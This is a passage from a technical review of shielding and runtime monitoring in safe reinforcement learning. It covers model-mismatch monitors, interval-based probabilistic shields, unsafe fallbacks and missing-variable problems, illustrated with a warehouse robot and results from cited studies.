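The second case resembles the paradise state, except that the restrictions return as soon as a transition fits the model again. The argument for lifting them is that once the model is wrong, an action it forbids may be the one that prevents a crash. The safety theorem covers only environments that the model describes accurately.

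Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that has to follow another without hitting it or falling too far behind. They trained agents for 100,000 steps and then tried the learned policies from 12,848 starting states. In one version, the simulator moved the cars 2 units closer together with probability 5%, which the model didn't allow for.

| | Crashes | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
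|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, with the method | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model, ordinary learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% position errors, with the method | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 5% position errors, ordinary learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The method prevented nearly all crashes, but the agent's car usually lost the car it was following. A variant rewarded the agent for returning to states that the model describes. With position errors at 50% of steps, this reduced crashes slightly, from 41 to 34.

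These position errors were random and didn't depend on the agent's actions. A missing variable such as load has a persistent effect, because a heavier car brakes worse every time. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) tested a case closer to this by multiplying the car's acceleration by an unknown factor that stayed the same throughout each episode.

The new method starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. After each step, the software removes any candidate that is inconsistent with what happened. An active version also favours actions whose results would rule out candidates. In 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, while Justified Speculative Control had 204.

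For example, the train from the previous section, travelling at 20 metres per second, needs 200 metres to stop on level track and 400 metres on the slope. While both models remain possible, the agent has to brake early enough for the slope. If it tests the brakes for one second and the train slows by 1 metre per second instead of 0.5, the software can discard the slope model, and the agent is allowed to brake later.

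The guarantee requires one of the candidate models to be accurate for the whole run. If the track starts level and later slopes, neither the level model nor the slope model is accurate throughout, and the software may have discarded the slope model before the train reaches the slope. Fulton and Platzer restore all the candidates between tasks for a car that passes through an intersection and then a crosswalk.

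The published algorithm allows the actions that are safe under all remaining candidate models. If every candidate is ruled out, all actions meet this condition trivially and the agent is unrestricted, which is the same problem as with the paradise state. A practical implementation would need a fallback for this case as well.

### How many crossings reveal the loaded robot?

None of these checks would detect the error in the loaded warehouse robot's safety model. The model allows for both a safe crossing and a collision, so neither outcome contradicts it. It is wrong only about the probability of a collision, which it gives as 0.038 when the loaded robot's real risk is 0.20, so detecting the error requires statistics.

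The monitor also needs to know the robot's load, which the shield's observation map leaves out. The monitor can read the load from the robot's full state and keep a separate record of loaded crossings.

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, describe such monitors as gamblers who bet against the model. The monitor starts with a capital of 1. After each loaded crossing, it multiplies the capital by the suspected probability of the outcome divided by the model's probability:

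- after a collision, by 0.20/0.038 ≈ 5.26,
- after a safe crossing, by 0.80/0.962 ≈ 0.83.

If the model is right, the average factor is 0.038 × 5.26 + 0.962 × 0.83 ≈ 1, so the capital doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, so a monitor that raises the alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the robot runs. An ordinary 5% significance test, repeated after every crossing, would almost certainly give a false alarm eventually.

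If the real risk is 0.20, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of

0.20 · ln 5.26 + 0.80 · ln 0.83 ≈ 0.185

per loaded crossing. It reaches ln 20 ≈ 3.0 after about 3.0/0.185 ≈ 16 loaded crossings, or slightly more because the capital moves in jumps. By then there will have been about three collisions. A single collision can't trigger the alarm, since it raises the capital to 5.26 at most.

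A simpler test gives a similar result. The designer waits for 20 loaded crossings and rejects the model if there are three or more collisions. This test has about a 4% chance of a false alarm and about a 79% chance of detecting the error.

The comparison has to separate loaded from empty crossings. The next table gives the approximate number of crossings of both kinds before an alarm, assuming that the monitor uses the best odds in each case:

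| Share of crossings with a load | Overall collision rate | Crossings needed without separating | Crossings needed with loaded ones separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.038 | No number is enough | 160 |
| 20% | 0.056 | 770 | 80 |
| 60% | 0.128 | 43 | 27 |

At 10%, the overall rate matches the model exactly, as it did in the recorded runs. Separating the crossings matters most early in training, when the robot rarely carries anything.

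If the designer doesn't know which variable to suspect, the monitor can keep a separate capital for each of ten variables and raise the alarm when the average capital reaches 20, which happens at the latest when one capital reaches 200. If load is one of the ten, this takes about ln 200/0.185 ≈ 29 loaded crossings instead of 16, so testing nine extra variables adds only about 13 crossings. But the robot has to measure every variable tested. For example, the monitor can't separate wet floors from dry ones if the robot can't detect the difference.

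### Monitors that don't know what to look for

The calculation also assumes that the monitor knows the loaded robot's real risk, which it would normally have to learn. Kurečka and colleagues show how much this can cost. In their example, an agent moves left or right along a line of 13 cells. The model says that a move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, but an unmodelled wind makes it 0.95 to the right and 0.55 to the left. When the agent chose left 90% of the time, the average time to an alarm depended on what the monitor used:

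| Information the monitor used | Steps to an alarm |
|---|---|
| The real effect of the wind, known in advance | 130 |
| The agent's coordinates | 350 |
| How probable the model considered each outcome | 1,200 |
| Every combination of cell, action and outcome separately | 2,100 |

The last monitor had to detect the wind separately in every cell, while the monitor with coordinates could combine evidence from all cells because the wind pushed the agent in the same direction everywhere.

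The monitor that used only the model's probabilities couldn't detect the wind when the agent chose left and right equally often. The agent slipped on 45% of moves to the left and 5% of moves to the right, so the average was 25%, as the model predicted. The loaded robot example has the same problem, with load in place of direction.

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that measure how well a model predicts each next state. One compares two models on the same observations and can often identify the better one after a few hundred observations. A designer could use it to compare a model that includes the load with one that doesn't. Another monitor gives more weight to transitions that matter for safety, so that thousands of accurate predictions about empty aisles don't hide a few bad ones at the crossing.

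### Detecting the error before an accident

An alarm that takes three collisions to trigger allows a lot of harm, and even one collision is too many if it could kill someone. It's better to monitor something harmless that the missing variable also affects. If an unloaded robot stops within 1 metre and a loaded one needs 3, a single stop in an empty aisle reveals the difference. This works only if the safety model predicts stopping distances, not just the probability of a collision.

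A missing variable can make a safety label wrong without affecting any prediction. The robot that carries paint thinner up to the welders moves exactly as its model predicts, so comparing predicted and observed movements can't reveal the error.

A monitor also gets no data on situations that haven't occurred. For example, nothing earlier in the game shows that the arcade ghost speeds up when 20 dots are left. The shield also keeps some errors from being detected, because the agent never takes the actions it blocks. Once the refitted crossing model makes the shield block every crossing, the monitor receives no more data on crossings and can't detect that the empty robot's risk is below the threshold.

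### When the fallback is unsafe too

Once an alarm sounds, the agent needs something safe to do. Braking is the obvious choice for many robots, but it isn't always safe. A robot that brakes in the middle of the crossing stops in the cart's path, when it would have been safer to keep going. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a drone that lands immediately may come down on a road. Standing still doesn't protect Pac-Man from an approaching ghost.

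Braking may also depend on the variable that the model left out. Suppose the alarm triggers braking 2 metres from the cart. An empty robot stops in time, but a loaded one needs 3 metres and hits the cart. The load that caused the alarm also makes the robot stop too late. A designer should therefore check the fallback for every plausible value of the suspected variables and make sure it starts early enough for the worst one.

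A fallback may be safe only for a limited time. In the tank that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, closing the valve at 98 litres prevents an overflow, but the tank must not run dry either. If people draw 1 litre a second, the level reaches the lower limit of 1 litre after 97 seconds. Someone has to find the fault before then, or the controller needs a second fallback.

The monitor should also require more evidence when the fallback is more disruptive. If an alarm shuts down the warehouse, even a 5% chance of a false alarm may be too high. If loaded robots only have to take a longer route until engineers update the model, the designer can accept more false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 4 raises the limit on the probability of a false alarm to 25%, but it cuts the expected wait for an alarm from about 16 loaded crossings to about 8, and the expected number of collisions from about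 three to between one and two.

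## How can a safety model allow for what it has left out?

A designer who learns that the robot's load affects the risk of crossing can repair the safety model in several ways. As before, the probability that a crossing causes a collision is 0.02 when the robot is empty and 0.20 when it is loaded, and the risk threshold is 0.05.

| Repair | Risk the shield assumes | Empty robot | Loaded robot |
|---|---|---|---|
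| Add load to the model | 0.02 or 0.20, depending on the load | May cross | Blocked |
| Leave load free | 0.20 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Refit one average | 0.038 before training, 0.128 after it | May cross, later blocked | May cross, later blocked |
| Infer the load from measurements | 0.20, then 0.02 if the measurements point to an empty robot | Blocked at first, then may cross | Blocked |

Adding load to the model gives the right decision in both cases, but it doubles the number of states, and the robot needs a sensor for its load. One extra variable is manageable, but ten yes-or-no variables would multiply the number of states by 1,024, so a designer can't add everything that might matter.

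Leaving the robot's load unconstrained in the model requires no sensor and no extra states. But the shield then assumes the worst load at every step, so even an empty robot always has to take the longer route.

Refitting the average is the easiest repair because it keeps the model's structure, but no single number suits both the loaded and the empty robot. Refitting is also slow. Suppose the model is based on 1,000 crossings with 38 collisions, and the trained robot now carries a load on 60% of its crossings. The running average passes 0.05 only after about 154 more crossings, during which the robot has about 20 more collisions. From then on, the shield blocks the robot whether or not it is carrying a load.

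Inferring the load is useful if the robot can't weigh its parcels but can measure something they affect, such as how quickly it slows down.

### Intervals around sampled probabilities

Even with load in the model, the designer has to estimate the two risks from data, and an estimate can be too low by chance. If an action's real risk is 0.06, 50 trials have about a 42% chance of producing two or fewer collisions. The estimate is then at most 0.04, and the shield allows an action it should block.

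Hamel-De le Court and colleagues protect against this by replacing each estimated probability with a Clopper–Pearson interval. Suppose k of N samples led to a certain next state. The lower end of the interval is the probability p at which the chance of getting k or more such samples is τ/2. The upper end is the p at which the chance of getting k or fewer is τ/2. The interval contains the true probability with confidence at least 1 − τ.

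Suppose a robot has 18 collisions in 900 crossings when empty and 20 in 100 when loaded. The 95% intervals for its collision probability are about 0.012 to 0.031 when empty and 0.13 to 0.29 when loaded. The shield uses the upper end of each interval, so it lets the empty robot cross, since 0.031 is below the threshold, and blocks the loaded one.

A model has many intervals, and the guarantee depends on all of them being correct. With ψ possible transitions, they are all correct with probability at least 1 − ψτ. For an overall confidence of 95%, the designer therefore sets τ to 0.05/ψ.

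The value of ψ depends on whether the designer knows the transition graph, which lists the states that can follow each action. One of the test environments is a 15×15 grid with five actions and at most five outcomes per action. With a known graph, there are at most 225 × 5 × 5 = 5,625 transitions. If the graph is unknown, any state might follow any other, so there are 225² × 5 = 253,125 possible transitions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the larger number widens each interval by only about 14%.

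Unseen transitions are a bigger problem. If 100 tries of an action never lead to a particular cell, the upper limit on the probability of that transition is still about 0.15 with the larger ψ. The shield would have to treat it as possible for a single step to end on a bomb at the far side of the grid.

To rule out such jumps, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If this minimum is 0.02 and the lower limits on the probabilities of the observed next states add up to 0.985, at most 0.015 is left, too little for another transition.

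### What the intervals don't cover

The intervals cover sampling error. They cover an omitted variable only if the sampling does.

Suppose the model leaves out the robot's load, and the designer samples crossings with the robot loaded 10% of the time. After 1,000 crossings with 38 collisions, the upper limit on the collision risk is about 0.052, so the shield blocks the crossing. After 10,000 crossings, the limit falls to about 0.042, so the shield allows it. The extra data makes the shield less safe, because the loaded robot can now cross at a real risk of 0.20.

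The soundness theorem for learned models requires the quotient's true probabilities to lie within the learned intervals. Here the quotient has no single true collision probability, because it merges states with different risks. To cover both risks, the designer would have to sample empty and loaded crossings separately and use an interval that spans the two results, from 0.012 to 0.29. The shield would then block every crossing, as it does when the model leaves load free.

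The assumptions about the graph can fail in the same way. If only a loaded robot can tip over, and every sampled robot was empty, the data will contain no falls. The minimum-probability rule may then exclude falling.

### Experiments with robust shields

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their method on two versions each of three environments:

| Environment | Safety requirement | Required probability |
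|---|---|---|
| Media player | Use the fast action at most 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 |
| Media player, second version | Keep the danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb grid | Never step on a bomb | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb grid, second version | After a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for another step | 0.99 |
| Pac-Man | Never meet the ghost | 0.95 |
| Pac-Man with slippery moves | Never meet the ghost | 0.5 |

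They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, with an overall confidence of 95%. They compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, one used point estimates, and two used intervals, one for a known graph and one for an unknown graph.

The interval shields met the required probability wherever the researchers could build them. The point-estimate shield often failed to meet it at small and moderate sample sizes, for instance in Pac-Man, although it tended to lead to a high reward. With few samples, the interval shields were restrictive and led to lower rewards. As the number of samples grew, their rewards approached those of the shield with the true probabilities.

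In slippery Pac-Man, the smallest samples produced no interval shield, because the intervals were so wide that even the safest policy might have exceeded the permitted risk.

Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, though the published figures average the evaluations over training and over three runs. This is enough to show large failures of the point-estimate shield but not to confirm a limit such as 95% precisely, so confidence in the interval shields has to come mainly from the proof. The experiments also don't test what happens when the model leaves out a variable that affects safety, since the coins and the media player's buffer don't affect it.

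The method needs about 89 million samples for the second media player, or 20,000 for each of 2,222 × 2 cases. Collecting that many is possible in a simulator that can start from any state, but not on a warehouse robot.

A further theorem bounds the reward lost by using a learned model. It assumes that the record of merged states determines the full history, as in the earlier result on reward, and that the learned model has the right graph. Let η be the largest difference between the true probability of any one-step event and the probability that a distribution in the learned set gives it. H bounds the expected time until the run either violates the property or becomes permanently safe. κ is the margin by which some policy beats the safety requirement even in the worst case. If the total reward lies between −B and B and the shield's risk bounds are exact for the learned model, the loss is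 at most

2B · ηH / (κ + ηH).

For a maze with 28 coins, H = 20 and κ = 0.04, the theorem limits the loss to about 2.7 coins when η = 0.0001. When η = 0.01, which is roughly what 20,000 samples per action can achieve, the bound is about 47 coins, more than the maze contains. The experiments therefore give better evidence than the theorem does that these shields allow a good reward.

### When the data can't be extended

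A company may have only the records of an earlier controller and no simulator. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from such a fixed dataset. The designer supplies the transition graph and says which states are unsafe. Each interval extends on both sides of the estimate by

√(ln(2/τ) / 2N),

where N is the number of times the dataset contains the action in that state.

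This formula is simple but needs more data than the Clopper–Pearson interval when the risk is small. If the observed collision rate is 0.02, showing with 95% confidence that the empty robot's risk is below 0.05 takes about 2,050 crossings with this formula and about 250 with the Clopper–Pearson interval.

The method also limits changes to the earlier controller's policy. Where the dataset contains too few examples of an action, the new policy takes it exactly as often as the old one did. In tests on four benchmarks, adding the shield improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data was scarce.

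Neither precaution would help if the dataset didn't record the load. The dataset could contain thousands of crossings, enough to narrow the interval and permit a change of policy, but the robot would be empty in most of them. With a fixed dataset, the designer can't test loaded crossings separately.

### Updating the probabilities during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the same kind of shield but collects the data while the agent learns. The designer provides the states and the transition graph. By default, the software updates its estimates and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

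With no data at the start, almost every action looks too dangerous. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows any action whose estimated risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. This can keep the agent on a familiar route, as in the aircraft task.

The researchers partly compensate for what the safety model leaves out by letting the agent ignore the shield on 5% of training steps and pick any action at random. In two of the five test environments, agents that always obeyed the shield missed better routes. The random steps make training less safe, so the method isn't suitable where a single violation is unacceptable.

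Another option is an optimistic shield, which uses the best value in each interval instead of the worst. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the optimistic shield allows it and the robust one blocks it.

The choice of interval is also a compromise between narrowness and guaranteed coverage. The default method gives its starting interval the weight of up to 10 earlier observations. If the interval for a collision starts at about 0 to 1, the upper limit for the empty robot falls below 0.05 after about 320 crossings. However, this interval has no guaranteed coverage. After 10,000 crossings, its upper end is only 0.001 above the estimate, less than the typical sampling error of 0.0014. The researchers also tested intervals with a statistical guarantee, but these sometimes remained too wide to be useful.

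The results near the gravity well, averaged over 100 runs, show what it costs not to know the probabilities:

| Shield | Average reward after training | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Learned during training | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The learned shield was about as safe as the one with the true probabilities, but agents using it earned less than half as much reward. A designer with a reliable source of data from outside training would do better to use it.

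This method can correct for wrong initial beliefs about the probabilities but not for a missing state variable, because it never splits a state in two. If the model has no variable for load, each update still averages over empty and loaded crossings.

### Narrowing an unknown quantity from measurements

Feng and colleagues let the designer declare a quantity as unknown and give it safe initial limits, which measurements then narrow.

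In one version of their train model, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If the strongest braking command is −B, the train can count on a deceleration of at least

θ_low · B − φ_high,

where θ_low is the current lower limit on θ and φ_high is the upper limit on φ. The designer proves once, before the train runs, that the control rules are safe for every value within the limits. At run time, the software only has to update the limits and evaluate a formula. In the experiments, this increased training time by at most 15%.

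The same approach could work for the warehouse robot. Suppose it travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 m/s² when empty, which gives a stopping distance of 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre. With a full load, it brakes at 0.67 m/s² and takes 3 metres to stop. Its sensor measures deceleration with a standard error of 0.3 m/s².

The designer accepts a 1 in 10 million chance that the new limit is wrong, which requires a margin of 5.2 standard errors. A single measurement of 2 m/s² then gives a limit of only 2 − 5.2 × 0.3 = 0.44 m/s², which is worse than the initial limit. Averaging 16 measurements cuts the standard error to a quarter, so an average of 2 m/s² gives a limit of 2 − 0.39 = 1.61 m/s². The shield can then use a stopping distance of about 1.24 metres instead of 3.

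Every such update uses part of a safety budget, the total probability of error that the designer accepts. In most of their experiments, Feng and colleagues allowed an error probability of 10⁻⁷ per episode, which adds up to at most 0.001 over 10,000 episodes. The agent can learn when to use the budget. Combining measurements in small batches works best on irregular tracks with accurate sensors, because the estimate stays current as the slope changes. Larger batches are better on smoother tracks with noisy sensors. The learned strategies matched the best fixed strategy in both cases.

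An agent can also learn to seek information. In the river task, the robot learned to approach the bank, switch on its lamp and move along the water until it found the bridge. A warehouse robot could similarly learn to test its brakes in an empty aisle before it reaches a crossing.

This approach lets the designer declare an unknown effect without listing its causes. A limit on braking covers a heavy load, worn brake pads and a wet floor alike, even if the designer thought of only one of them. But it doesn't cover other kinds of effects. For example, a parcel that sticks out in front makes the robot longer without changing how it brakes.

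The unknown quantity also has to behave as the designer assumed. If the robot is measured empty and found to brake at 1.61 m/s², then picks up a heavy parcel, the limit is wrong and the theorem no longer applies. Feng and colleagues' method can handle a slope that changes along the track, but only if the designer can bound how fast it changes. If the track's effect on acceleration changes by at most 0.001 m/s² per metre, a measurement is still useful 100 metres later with an extra margin of 0.1 m/s². A parcel changes the load all at once, so the warehouse designer would have to return to the initial limits after every visit to a shelf, as Feng and colleagues do at the start of each episode when the environment may have changed.

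### Learning the dynamics without equations

Some methods learn the dynamics from data, so the designer doesn't have to supply equations. Kwon and colleagues train a set of neural networks on movements recorded under different conditions, then predict each next state as a weighted sum of the networks' outputs. At run time, the software sets the weights to best fit the robot's recent movements. A heavier load would change which weights fit best, so the shield could adapt without a load sensor.

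The shield uses a technique called conformal prediction to add a safety margin based on past prediction errors. With 99 past errors and a 5% allowance, the basic version uses the 95th smallest error as its margin. This assumes that future errors resemble past ones, which is false just after the robot picks up a parcel. The adaptive version that Kwon and colleagues use changes the margin when predictions get worse, but only after some bad predictions have occurred.

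The guarantee applies to the average rate of violations over a long run, and its strength depends on the prediction error. A limit of 1% would permit 10 violations in 1,000 steps. That may be acceptable for minor contacts between robots, but not for collisions with people.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. As in model-predictive shielding, the shield checks before each action that a backup controller could still return the system to a safe region. The designer has to supply the controller and the region.

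At the end of training, the shielded agents had no safety violations in any of ten environments, but some violations occurred early in training, while the model's uncertainty estimates were still inaccurate. The shield kept a simulated hopping robot safe only by overriding the agent at every step, because the backup controller could guarantee safety only in a small region.

A Gaussian process's uncertainty shrinks where it has more data. If all the data came from an empty robot and the model has no input for load, its uncertainty about braking will be low even when the robot is loaded and its predictions are wrong. The region the designer supplied may also be safe only for an empty robot.

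### Adding states from experience

A shield can also use the order of past actions to discover a distinction that its model is missing. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* described such a method in 2022. Its model is a Mealy machine, an automaton that responds to each input with an output such as "safe" or "collision". The learning algorithm, like the one Tappler and colleagues used, merges states in a tree of recorded sequences unless the merged model would predict two different outputs for the same inputs.

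Suppose a robot that brakes 2 metres from the cart always stops in time when empty and always hits the cart when loaded. Braking after "pick up parcel" then has a different output from braking without a parcel. Once the data contain both cases, the algorithm has to keep the two states separate, so the model distinguishes loaded from empty robots even though nobody included a variable for load.

With little data, the algorithm could easily merge states that only appear to be the same. The researchers therefore allow a merge only if the two states share a long enough sequence of inputs and outputs. The shield treats actions it has no data on as safe, so it can't prevent the first accident of a new kind. Its safety guarantee applies only once the agent has explored enough for the model to be correct about every action the shield allows.

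The method requires that the same inputs always produce the same output, so it can't handle the original crossing example, where a loaded robot sometimes collides and sometimes doesn't. The inputs may include the environment's moves, so the method could still work if the cart's position determined whether the robot collided. The statistical comparison that Tappler and colleagues use doesn't have this restriction.

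The researchers ran 30 trials on each of seven tasks. On every task, the shield reduced the average number of training episodes with unwanted behaviour. The reduction was about 77% for a racing car but only about 20% in a grid with another robot that moved at random, where the average fell from 6,996 to 5,623.

The effect on the trained agents was mixed. In a taxi task, the share of safe test episodes rose from 57% to 100%. In the grid with the other robot, it fell from 80% to 73%, and the average reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07. The researchers suggest that the shield blocked useful actions because the model treated them as similar to dangerous ones. Learning the model also added up to about two and a half hours to each run.

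The algorithm can separate states only if their recorded outputs eventually differ. After a collision or two, it could learn that a loaded robot brakes badly. But if no output marks it as a violation to carry paint thinner past the welding station, a robot with thinner produces the same record as one without it, and the algorithm may merge the two states.
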